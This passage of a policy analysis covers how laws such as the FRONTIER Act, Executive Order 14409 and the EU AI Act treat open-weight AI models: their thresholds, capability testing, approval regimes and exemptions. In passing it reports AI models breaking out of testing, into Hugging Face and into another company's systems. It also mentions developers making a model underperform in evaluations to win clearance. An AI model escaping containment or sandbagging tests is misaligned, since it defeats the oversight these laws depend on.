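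But the bill also requires a large developer to have earned more than $50 million in three years, however much it spends. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that under the June draft, a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties. One lab it mentions is SSI, which it values at $32 billion. It credits the July bill with fixing this, but the fix is only partial. Such a lab would now have to file the reports required in the lowest tier, but it could not become a large developer until it met the revenue condition. The open lab in the example would also stay in the lowest tier, because it earns only $30 million in three years. Deleting the revenue condition would close the gap, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can presumably afford an audit.

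Another small flaw is that the bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards its tiers. A lab that has spent $980 million becomes a large developer if it spends another $20 million on safety tests. Open developers have more to test, so they reach the threshold slightly sooner. The bill could exclude both kinds of spending with no loss.

A spending test will still miss cheap imitators, such as the distilled student. It could also miss a project that trains on donated supercomputer time, because the bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred".

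### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main object of regulation. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold is higher than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years, but including planned spending lets the law apply before a new lab finishes its first model.

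One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that the companies resemble banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if internal controls fail. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a company's spending. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

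Some dangers don't belong to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each well below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge working with a weaker model that has it, a risk that testing either one alone would miss.

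These are good arguments for regulating what happens inside a company, but they are weaker for models released outside it. The banking comparison assumes that the company keeps running its product, whereas open weights are more like the drug. Once the developer publishes them, its monitoring and internal controls don't cover the copies other people run, and what matters is what the model can do and how easily people can change it.

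A pure company trigger could also treat similar releases very differently. If a firm like Nvidia published a small model for transcribing calls, a law that covered everything the company does might require a full risk assessment, while a start-up could publish an equally good model without one. For Nvidia this would be a tax on openness, since neither model adds any serious risk. Meanwhile, a lab that spent $200 million on a dangerous model would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for requirements that concern particular models. For open weights, the sensible approach is for regulators to use spending to decide which developers must check their models for danger, and then use each model's abilities to decide what happens next.

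### Publication as a trigger

A duty triggered by publication alone would apply to every downloadable model, including harmless ones, but to no closed models. It would not have applied to OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face. A duty triggered by offering a model to customers can also miss incidents like this. Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that prompted it.

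It is more reasonable to treat publication as one form of deployment. A 2025 federal bill did this, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It prohibited developers from deploying a model, including by open-source release, unless they were complying with a government evaluation programme, and it covered only models above a high compute threshold.

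The FRONTIER Act also mentions publication in its definition of a "substantial modification", which is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". The bill's examples include releasing a model weight, letting users fine-tune the model, and adding a new feature. A developer that makes such a change must publish a new report.

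Because the clause concerns a change, it affects only developers that have already deployed the model in some other way. A lab that publishes on the first day files one report. A company in Moonshot's position, which sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days and then published it, might have to file two. "Might" is necessary because the bill is unclear about whether releasing weights always calls for an assessment or only sometimes does. It leaves the criteria to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. (Those regulations could also tidy up the wording. The bill defines a model weight as a single number, so publishing one number out of trillions is, read literally, an example of a significant change.)

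This clause does not tax openness for models near the frontier. The first assessment may have relied on filters and account checks that do not apply to downloaded weights. In that case, testing the versions that users could make is worth the extra cost, as in the earlier worked example. For a model far behind the frontier, the same testing is a tax on openness, and the bill's compute threshold will exempt fewer of these models as computing gets cheaper.

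A repeated assessment would be a tax at any level of ability if the first one had already covered the bare weights. One more sentence would prevent that:

> A developer need not repeat an assessment that covered the published weights and their foreseeable modifications, unless new evidence has made it unreliable.

### How to write a capability trigger

Legislators care about what a model can do, but capability is the hardest trigger to write into law. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write a good one yet. Researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and an ability may appear halfway through training, when it is hardest to assess. Worse, a law that applies only to developers that find a dangerous ability gives them a reason not to look for one.

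The first objection applies mainly to properties such as a tendency to deceive. It is weaker for a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking, which developers already measure, though imperfectly. A usable trigger based on these abilities has to specify five things.

A definition of covered models must name the harm it is meant to prevent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also lists kinds of conduct, including help with biological and cyber weapons. The words "single incident" exclude a model that helps with ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each, although together they cost $2 billion. This may be deliberate, since better ordinary security would stop many such attacks. But the drafters should decide this openly, because criminals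 were using open models for cheap, repeated attacks in the autumn of 2026.

The trigger must also specify how much help counts, and for whom. Suppose that 4 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 12 out of 100 complete it with the model as well. The model triples the success rate but raises it by only eight percentage points. A rule covering any model that doubles the success rate would include this one, but a rule requiring a rise of ten points would not. The same model might make no difference to an expert. OpenAI rightly bases its "High" level on help to novices but does not say how much help is "meaningful", which a regulation could define with figures like these.

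Tests of an open model should use a version with its refusals removed. The rule must also cover unclear results, which are often found in biology. An open developer cannot release a model provisionally, so if the rule treats every unclear result as dangerous, uncertainty alone could keep the weights private for years. A fairer rule would require a stronger test after an unclear result and set a deadline for the regulator to decide.

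Fourth, the trigger needs a baseline, meaning the existing sources of help that the test compares the model with. The FRONTIER Act's baseline has a fault, discussed in the next part, that particularly affects open developers.

Finally, someone has to keep the thresholds up to date. The FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but allows only increases. That restriction can conflict with the bill's instruction that each threshold cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, with allowance for more efficient hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If a distilled model became dangerous at 3 × 10^24 operations,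 the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

Other laws assign the job of updating the definition differently. California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, taking account of international and federal ones. Under the 2025 federal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which is probably too slow. The EU lets the European Commission change the compute threshold and also designate a particular model below it. Designation is the better way to deal with distillation, because the regulator can cover one dangerous model without lowering the threshold for harmless ones. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, and an open developer should be able to get a ruling before it publishes the weights.

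### The baseline in the FRONTIER Act

The bill does not count information from a model as a catastrophic risk if it is already public "from a source other than a foundation model". For example, a model that repeats a laboratory method from a textbook adds no catastrophic risk under the bill. The exclusion does not apply if the only public source is another AI model, even one that anyone can download.

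This amounts to comparing each release with a world that has no AI models. Suppose people can already download a model that gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen, and a second developer finishes one that gives the same help. Publishing the second model adds almost no harm, so H(open) − H(closed) is close to zero. The developer must still treat that help as a catastrophic risk. If it has to pay $3 million more to assess the versions that users could make, nearly all of that is a tax on openness. For a model that gives more help than anything people can already download, the extra assessment prevents harm, and the clause need not be a tax.

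Another part of the same definition may offer developers a way out. One of the incidents it lists is a model providing help "that is not publicly available" with a weapon. In ordinary English, help from a model that anyone can download is publicly available. A developer could therefore argue that such help is not a catastrophic risk and needs no exclusion. A court might reply that the drafters would probably not have written "other than a foundation model" if they had meant other models to count as public sources. Nobody should have to rely on the first argument to publish a frontier model.

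The exclusion also covers only "information". A model that breaks into a network by itself carries out the attack, which a textbook describing the technique cannot do, so the bill has almost no baseline for cyberattacks.

The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from each pointing to the last release while the total danger grows, as it did in the earlier example of twelve releases. If the bill simply deleted the reference to foundation models, a developer might also cite an answer that somebody once tricked out of a closed model. A narrower change would deal with both problems:

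> Catastrophic risk does not include a risk from a capability no greater than that of a model whose weights have been available for public download for at least 90 days. The comparison shall use the same tests on both models, after the same modifications.

This turns the fix suggested earlier for the problem of small steps into a statutory rule that a developer can match the most capable model available but not exceed it. Both models must undergo the same modifications because an attacker could modify either.

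One drawback of the rule is that a careless foreign lab could raise the baseline for everyone by publishing a dangerous model. But refusing to count that model would not remove it from anyone's computer, and would burden the developers who obey the law. The 90 days give defenders a little time and prevent two companies from publishing models in the same week and citing each other's as the baseline.

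### A screen first, then a test

Nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone tests them, so a law cannot apply only to dangerous models from the outset. It should instead use two triggers in order. Compute and spending are easy to check, so they can determine who must test. The test results then determine who bears the other duties.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 open models a year exceed the compute or spending threshold, and that each costs $5 million to test and $10 million to bring into compliance with the remaining duties. A law that places every duty on all 20 costs $300 million. A two-stage law tests all 20 but places the remaining duties only on those found to have a dangerous capability. If there are four of those, it costs $100 million for the tests and $40 million for the duties. This saves $160 million by sparing 16 models that pose little danger from the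 remaining duties.

The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way. After the compute and spending screen, a large developer must set risk thresholds, assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the results in deciding whether to deploy it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and a model that falls below them still leaves its developer with the reports and the annual audit. A full two-stage clause could read:

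> A developer shall test a model for the listed capabilities before release if its training used more than 10^26 operations, if the developer and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months, or if the regulator gives notice of credible evidence that the model has a listed capability. A developer need not test a model that is clearly less capable than one that has already passed. If the tests show no listed capability, the developer shall file the results and has no further duty for that model except to give warning if it later learns of a serious danger. If the tests show a listed capability, or the developer has not completed them, all the duties in this Act apply.

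The last sentence addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about incentives, because a developer that refuses to test its model is subject to all the duties. A developer could still run weak tests, so the law needs to set minimum standards for them. The power to give notice can be used to cover a distilled student model that both screens miss, and the exception for less capable models exempts a large company's transcription software.

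The screen is not quite neutral, because testing an open model costs its developer $3 million more than testing a closed one, even if the model turns out to be harmless. With four dangerous models among 20, the extra testing is probably worth the money, since the chance of catching a serious danger should be well above the 3.75% at which the earlier example broke even. If the screen covered 200 models a year and still only four were dangerous, the chance would be 2%, and the test itself would be a tax on openness. The regulator therefore has a practical reason to raise the compute line if the tests almost never find anything.

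## Testing and approval before release

Testing before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because it is the regulator's last chance to act on every copy. In the earlier worked example, catching a serious danger saved $110 million under open release and $30 million under closed release. Suppose a second round of tests costs $500,000 and finds a danger that the first round missed in one model out of a hundred. The second round would then save an average of $1.1 million per open model and $300,000 per closed one, so it would be worth its cost only for open models. A regulator that required it only for them would treat them more strictly without taxing openness.

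A law can require only tests and reports, or it can also let the government block a release after seeing the results. The strictest version is an approval duty, under which the developer may not release the model until the government agrees.

### One standard and different test conditions

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model in a form that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by ten percentage points or more compared with using a search engine. Testers would use a harmless stand-in for the task. The evaluator first decides what skill, budget and tools to assume an attacker has, then prepares the version of the model that such an attacker could obtain. One group of novices works with that version and another with a search engine, and the evaluator compares the difference in their success rates with the ten-point limit.

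Evaluators need to prepare open and closed models differently for testing. An attacker reaches a closed model through the developer's service, so the evaluator leaves the filters and account checks on and tries to get around them. If the service offers fine-tuning, the evaluator tries that too. For an open model, the evaluator removes the refusals, trains the model further on relevant material and connects it to useful software, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

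| What the novices use | Successes out of 100 | Rise over a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 4 | |
| The model behind the developer's safeguards | 5 | 1 point |
| The weights with refusals removed | 12 | 8 points |
| The weights after further training, with added tools | 17 | 13 points |

The developer is allowed to sell access to this model but not to publish its weights. If the evaluator tested both releases with safeguards in place, the open release would pass, even though anyone could modify the weights to produce the version in the last row. If the evaluator tested both after modification, the closed release would fail because of a version that no customer can get.

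The open release is also harder to measure. With 100 novices in each group, the 13-point rise has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true figure could easily be above or below the ten-point limit. The evaluator would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to be reasonably sure that it is above. For the closed release, 100 in each group are enough, because even the top of the range is below seven points. Few evaluators could recruit 2,000 novices for laboratory work, which helps explain why developers rely on written questions.

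Closed models should also face a rigorous test. The test should credit a filter only for the attacks it stops, and attackers still get around many filters. The developer's own staff may also use the model without its public safeguards, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a law that covers internal use should require a test of the model without those safeguards.

Tools and training methods will improve after release, and copies of an open model will improve with them. The evaluator can allow for this by testing with better tools than attackers have today, or by setting the limit lower. But a large allowance would block models based on a guess, so the regulator should publish the size of the allowance and the reason for it.

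A statute can express all this in the same words for both kinds of release:

> A developer shall test a covered model in each form the developer will make available, and in any form a skilled person could make from the model for no more than 1% of the original training cost. The evaluator shall give credit for a safeguard only if that person could not readily remove or avoid it.

### The tax under another name

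An open developer could reasonably object that this is neutral in wording but not in effect. Published weights predictably lose their filters, so a test that gives credit for filters will fail more open releases than closed ones. On this view, the law still penalizes openness, but through the evaluator's manual instead of the statute.

The reply is that the form of release affects the risk. Amodei's July essay for Anthropic leaves the size of that risk to be measured by testing. In the example, the open release fails because the modified model helps novices, and it would pass if the modified model helped them no more than a search engine did. A rule that presumed all open models dangerous would not let the developer pass by showing this.

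This reply works only if the test is realistic. Suppose the evaluator assumes an attacker with $50 million and a team of virologists, when the likely attacker has $50,000. The open release might then fail because of a modification nobody would make, and the developer would lose the value of publishing while the public gained almost nothing. The test would tax openness in the same way if the evaluator accepted a closed developer's filters without attacking them, or ignored an equally capable model that people can already download.

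Another objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards the tests approve. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. The reply is fairly weak, since a distilled copy is a different and often worse model, and a developer can stop offering fine-tuning. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a stripped Chinese open model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This proves that the refusals were gone, but only a test like the one above could show whether the answer would have helped anybody.

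MacCarthy is more persuasive on Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which is closed, reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd if that plan excused version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 should have passed.

### Executive Order 14409 and the open-model exemption

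Several American developers agreed to government testing before the White House set up a programme. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024, and by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed the signing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the order and reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other industry figures.

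On 2 June 2026 the US president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

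Under the text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. These partners are selected organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. This sequence suits a closed developer that releases a model gradually. A developer that publishes its weights straight away has no partner stage, so it is unclear when its 30 days would start. The benchmark also covers only hacking, not biology, where the case for testing open models is strongest.

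The order does not exempt open models, but the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Developers of open models have none of these duties, so the framework is close to a tax on closed models.

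The administration had practical reasons for leaving out Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary programme works on companies that want the US government's goodwill. That doesn't explain why the exemption also covers American open developers, such as Meta and Nvidia. MacCarthy attributes this to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, which aimed to prevent a ban on open models and, in his view, went too far.

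The White House did not publish the framework, and critics on the left and right objected to the secrecy. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that the benchmark might have to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Representative Trahan made a similar complaint, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. Smaller labs feared a hidden licensing regime, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the framework, and on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that he had not.

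The administration argued in its defence that the rules had to be flexible. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. He has a fair point about fixed thresholds, but it doesn't justify keeping thresholds secret, least of all from open developers, who cannot adjust after release.

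In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments apply to companies rather than to particular models, so the auditors at Meta and Nvidia could also examine open releases. None of the milestones CNA lists would require either company to withhold weights that an auditor thought dangerous.

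The exemption may not last. Officials told companies in August that they might include open models later, and WIRED has since reported that an updated framework may soon do so, according to a brief in WorldPing's *The White House Is Going to Expand Its AI Policy*. WIRED's sources described a plan, and the August exemption is still the latest position reported in detail. Even if the administration drops the exemption, participation will be voluntary under the order as signed. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may face export controls. Such pressure works better on an American open developer than on Moonshot.

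### What the proposed laws would do to an open release

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed binding rules. Hashim and colleagues compare two of the newest bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft, drawing partly on Politico's reporting. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations in the Senate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI published its own plan on the day Trump signed the order.

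| Proposal | Who tests | Government's power over release | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | The evaluator cannot block deployment | Policy paper, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer, with regular reviews by independent evaluators | Block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Draft bill shown to lawmakers |
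| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Bill introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards and block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Still in dispute | Block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court | No published text by 14 September 2026 |

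None of these accounts describes separate rules for open weights in the bills, so the bills' effects depend on how their general terms apply to publishing weights.

OpenAI's plan would burden an open developer the least. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block deployment under the plan. A developer could therefore publish a model after a bad result, perhaps at the risk of a lawsuit. That is a serious gap for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are published. The Decoder suggests that mandatory testing would favour large companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. OpenAI would benefit from both, which is a good reason to check the test conditions.

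Anthropic's draft would let the government block a release only when the threat comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI escaping human control. The word "imminently" could make that power hard to use against open weights, because a model might be online for eight months before somebody trains it for use as a weapon, and a court might not consider that threat imminent on the day of release. If Anthropic wants the same protection from open and closed models, the bill should cover harm that becomes likely after release and that nobody could then stop. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether the government would need a court order, which could matter a great deal to a developer contesting a block.

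Amodei went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successors. Publishing the weights during that wait would let every other lab start using them. The rule would therefore also have to delay publication by open developers, and its drafter should say so explicitly.

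The MONITOR Act would burden openness most through the incentives of the officials who run it. An official who approves weights that later help kill people cannot undo the approval, and will probably be blamed. If the official refuses a harmless model, few people will ever know what they lost. With a closed model, the official can take a middle course, such as approving it for six months or only for vetted customers. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues for binding rules on the grounds that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. That supports requiring every developer to test, but it doesn't settle whether developers should be barred from releasing a model until the regulator responds.

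In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley co-led a bipartisan bill that would have required evaluation of the most advanced AI systems before they reached the market, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The SAFE AI Act requires tests before internal as well as external deployment, so a closed developer whose staff use a model without its public safeguards may have to test it in that form too. That raises the cost of closed development and narrows the gap between C(open) and C(closed), which is an unexpected advantage for open developers, although they would still pay extra to test for hostile fine-tuning. Placing evaluators inside a company would not work for a research collaboration spread over forty universities, which would need some other arrangement.

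The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. A closed developer can keep its service out of a state whose rules it cannot meet. An open developer may have to satisfy the strictest state before publishing anywhere, because a published file is available everywhere. One remedy would be for states to accept another government's test if it covered the same capability under the same conditions.

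The Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This raises a question that California's SB 1047 never settled: what counts as care when other people can remove the safeguards? Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the draft would cover. If the finished text covered only those three, it might place no duty on most open developers.

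Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Associated Press describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. A testing law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

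### Delay, fees and scarce evaluators

Delaying a release hurts anyone selling or publishing a model that rivals will soon overtake. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights, so a 30-day hold would have put it 94 days behind. If every rival waits equally long, no developer loses its place, though users still get the models later. However, an American lab would wait while a Chinese one might not.

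A closed developer also loses time, and under the August framework it loses some of its employees' use of the model. Anthropic said publicly that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a month's delay is not extreme by the industry's own standards. But Anthropic has other products to sell in the meantime, while an open lab that depends on a single release for attention, investment and hosting customers has less to support it during a delay.

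Earlier testing would shorten the wait, because the evaluator could work while the developer finished training. But officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. They are right to do so for open weights, because the last weeks of training can change what a model will do and the developer cannot correct the published copies. A sensible compromise is for the evaluator to run the slow tests on an early version and repeat only the most important ones on the final weights.

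Fees are another possible burden. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require federal approval for high-risk systems and fund the approving authority through charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A flat fee is the same for open and closed releases, but it is harder to afford for a lab that gives its model away. A fee per hour of testing would cost more for open weights because their tests take longer. A fee proportional to revenue would avoid both problems.

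Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers and is funded by their fees. The Straits Times reports that companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. If closed developers paid the largest fees, they would also have a say over how far evaluators go in modifying open competitors' models during testing. The regulator would need members from open-weight developers, and preferably public money for its testing staff.

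Even with more money, a country cannot get more evaluators immediately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has five teams, each available for 50 weeks a year. A closed model takes one team three weeks, and an open model takes six because of the fine-tuning. Testing 40 closed and 20 open models would take 240 of the 250 weeks. If developers submitted five more open models, the total would be 270, and each team would be four weeks behind by the end of the year. A queue like this delays all developers equally, but the regulator may be tempted to blame the open models and put them last.

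### Free speech and licences to publish

In the United States, an approval duty for open weights may also face a constitutional challenge. Courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that stop publication in advance. The Supreme Court established the rule against them in a newspaper case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), and software developers later used it against export controls. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an appeals panel held in 1999 that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision has little force as precedent. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

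Defenders of approval can answer that people don't read weights the way they read source code. Weights are numbers that make a machine do something, and a law against dangerous capabilities regulates what the machine does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not what it communicated. The analogy is imperfect because researchers do study weights, and they publish them partly so that others can check their work.

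American courts have not settled whether model weights are protected speech. If they are, a law that blocks only models found in testing to have a dangerous capability should be easier to defend than one that requires a licence for every large model. Procedure may matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there. Under the Senate draft as Stan describes it, the company would have to go to court instead. If *Freedman* applied to weights, that arrangement and any approval duty without a deadline would be open to legal challenge.

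A successful free-speech challenge could also put closed developers at a disadvantage. Courts might strike down the licence requirement for publishing weights but leave the one for hosted services in place. Closed developers would then need permission to release a model that an open developer could publish freely. A duty to test and report, without a power to block release, is much less vulnerable to such a challenge, though developers might still object to publishing the results.

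### Drafting options and their weaknesses

**A deadline with release by default** lets the developer release the model if the regulator has not decided by a fixed date. This protects developers from a slow or understaffed regulator. Suppose the regulator misses the date for one model in twenty, and that without the default each late model would wait another 60 days at a cost of $200,000 a day. The default saves an average of $600,000 per model. Near the frontier, where tests would catch a serious danger in one model in ten, releasing one in twenty unreviewed costs $550,000 per open model and $150,000 per closed one. On these figures, the default is clearly worthwhile for closed models and close to break-even for open ones.

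A short extension for worrying results would improve it:

> The regulator shall decide within 45 days of receiving complete test results. It may extend this period once, by 30 days, if it identifies in writing a result that suggests a listed capability. If the regulator has not obtained a court order against release by the end of the period, the developer may release the model.

The court order also partly addresses *Freedman*. But judges may find the evidence hard to assess, especially when part of it is classified, and may defer to whichever expert sounds more certain.

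**Publicly funded tests.** The government could pay the $3 million that openness adds to the cost of testing. For the 20 open models a year in the earlier example, that would cost $60 million a year. This would shift the financial burden from developers to taxpayers, who benefit from both the tests and the releases. Meta does not need the help, so the subsidy should go to developers with little revenue. The subsidy would not reduce delays or the shortage of evaluators. Evaluators would also need secure machines on which to modify the weights, because a leak would have the same effect as publishing them.

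**Staged release.** A developer can give the model to vetted defenders first, then sell access, and publish the weights last. Anthropic took the first step with its closed Mythos model in April 2026, giving selected partners time to strengthen their defences (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). OpenAI staged a release of weights in 2019, publishing four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest. Moonshot staged its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro more briefly, selling access for twelve days before it published the weights.

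Offering a model on a hosted service before releasing its weights gives defenders a head start and lets the developer see what people try to do with it. This reveals much less about what they could do after fine-tuning it, so two months without incident on a hosted service is poor evidence that the weights are safe. Giving out the weights early is also risky. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Early partners should normally use a hosted copy. A small lab without its own service could ask a cloud company to run one, but the law should not delay the lab's release if no host will take the model.

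**Automatic clearance.** A model could skip the full review if it is no more capable than one people can already download. This follows from the baseline rule suggested earlier for the FRONTIER Act, and it would save the most evaluator time. If 20 models a year were compared at $500,000 each and ten of them then avoided a $5 million test, the net saving would be $40 million a year. The comparison has to cover each dangerous capability separately, because a model with the same average score might be much better at virology. A developer could make its model underperform in the comparison to get it cleared, so the evaluator should choose the tests, modify both models itself and be able to demand a full review if something looks wrong.

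## Exemptions for open models

A legislature that thinks a duty is unfair to open developers can exempt them from it. The White House did this in August 2026, when it left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. The EU's AI Act has a much narrower exemption, which covers paperwork rather than safety duties and no longer applies once a model is powerful enough.

### What the EU AI Act excuses

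The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks well. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts any model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a thousandth of the American threshold for frontier models, so the Act covers many models that are well below the frontier.

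The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

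The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. The duties on training data and copyright remain because weights reveal little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

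This principle is sensible, since it excuses a duty only where publication serves the same purpose, but the Act applies it inconsistently. The exemption covers documentation of how the developer tested the model and what the tests found, which nobody can learn from the weights. The regulator can at least download an open model and run its own tests. The exemption also covers the duty to appoint a representative, though publishing a model doesn't give the regulator somebody in Europe to deal with. Conversely, a project that has already published its entire training dataset must still summarise it on the official template.

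The amendments of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the exemption in place. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still describes the exemption as applying to open-source models without systemic risk.

### Which models count as open

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to ask for a separate licence. The developer may require credit and require people who redistribute the model to use the same terms. It may also check the identity of people who download the model, and forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

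Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail this test even without the systemic-risk limit, because its largest hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The requirement that large products display the model's name might be allowed as a form of credit.

The developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, which the guidelines define broadly. A developer counts as making money if it offers the model only on its own site and shows advertisements to people there, or if it collects personal data from users, unless it needs the data strictly for security and gains nothing from it commercially. Selling optional support does not count, and neither does selling a premium version, as long as people can use the free one without it. A developer can therefore apparently sell hosted access and keep the exemption if the weights are also free to download. According to a recital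 to the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, posting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as making money.

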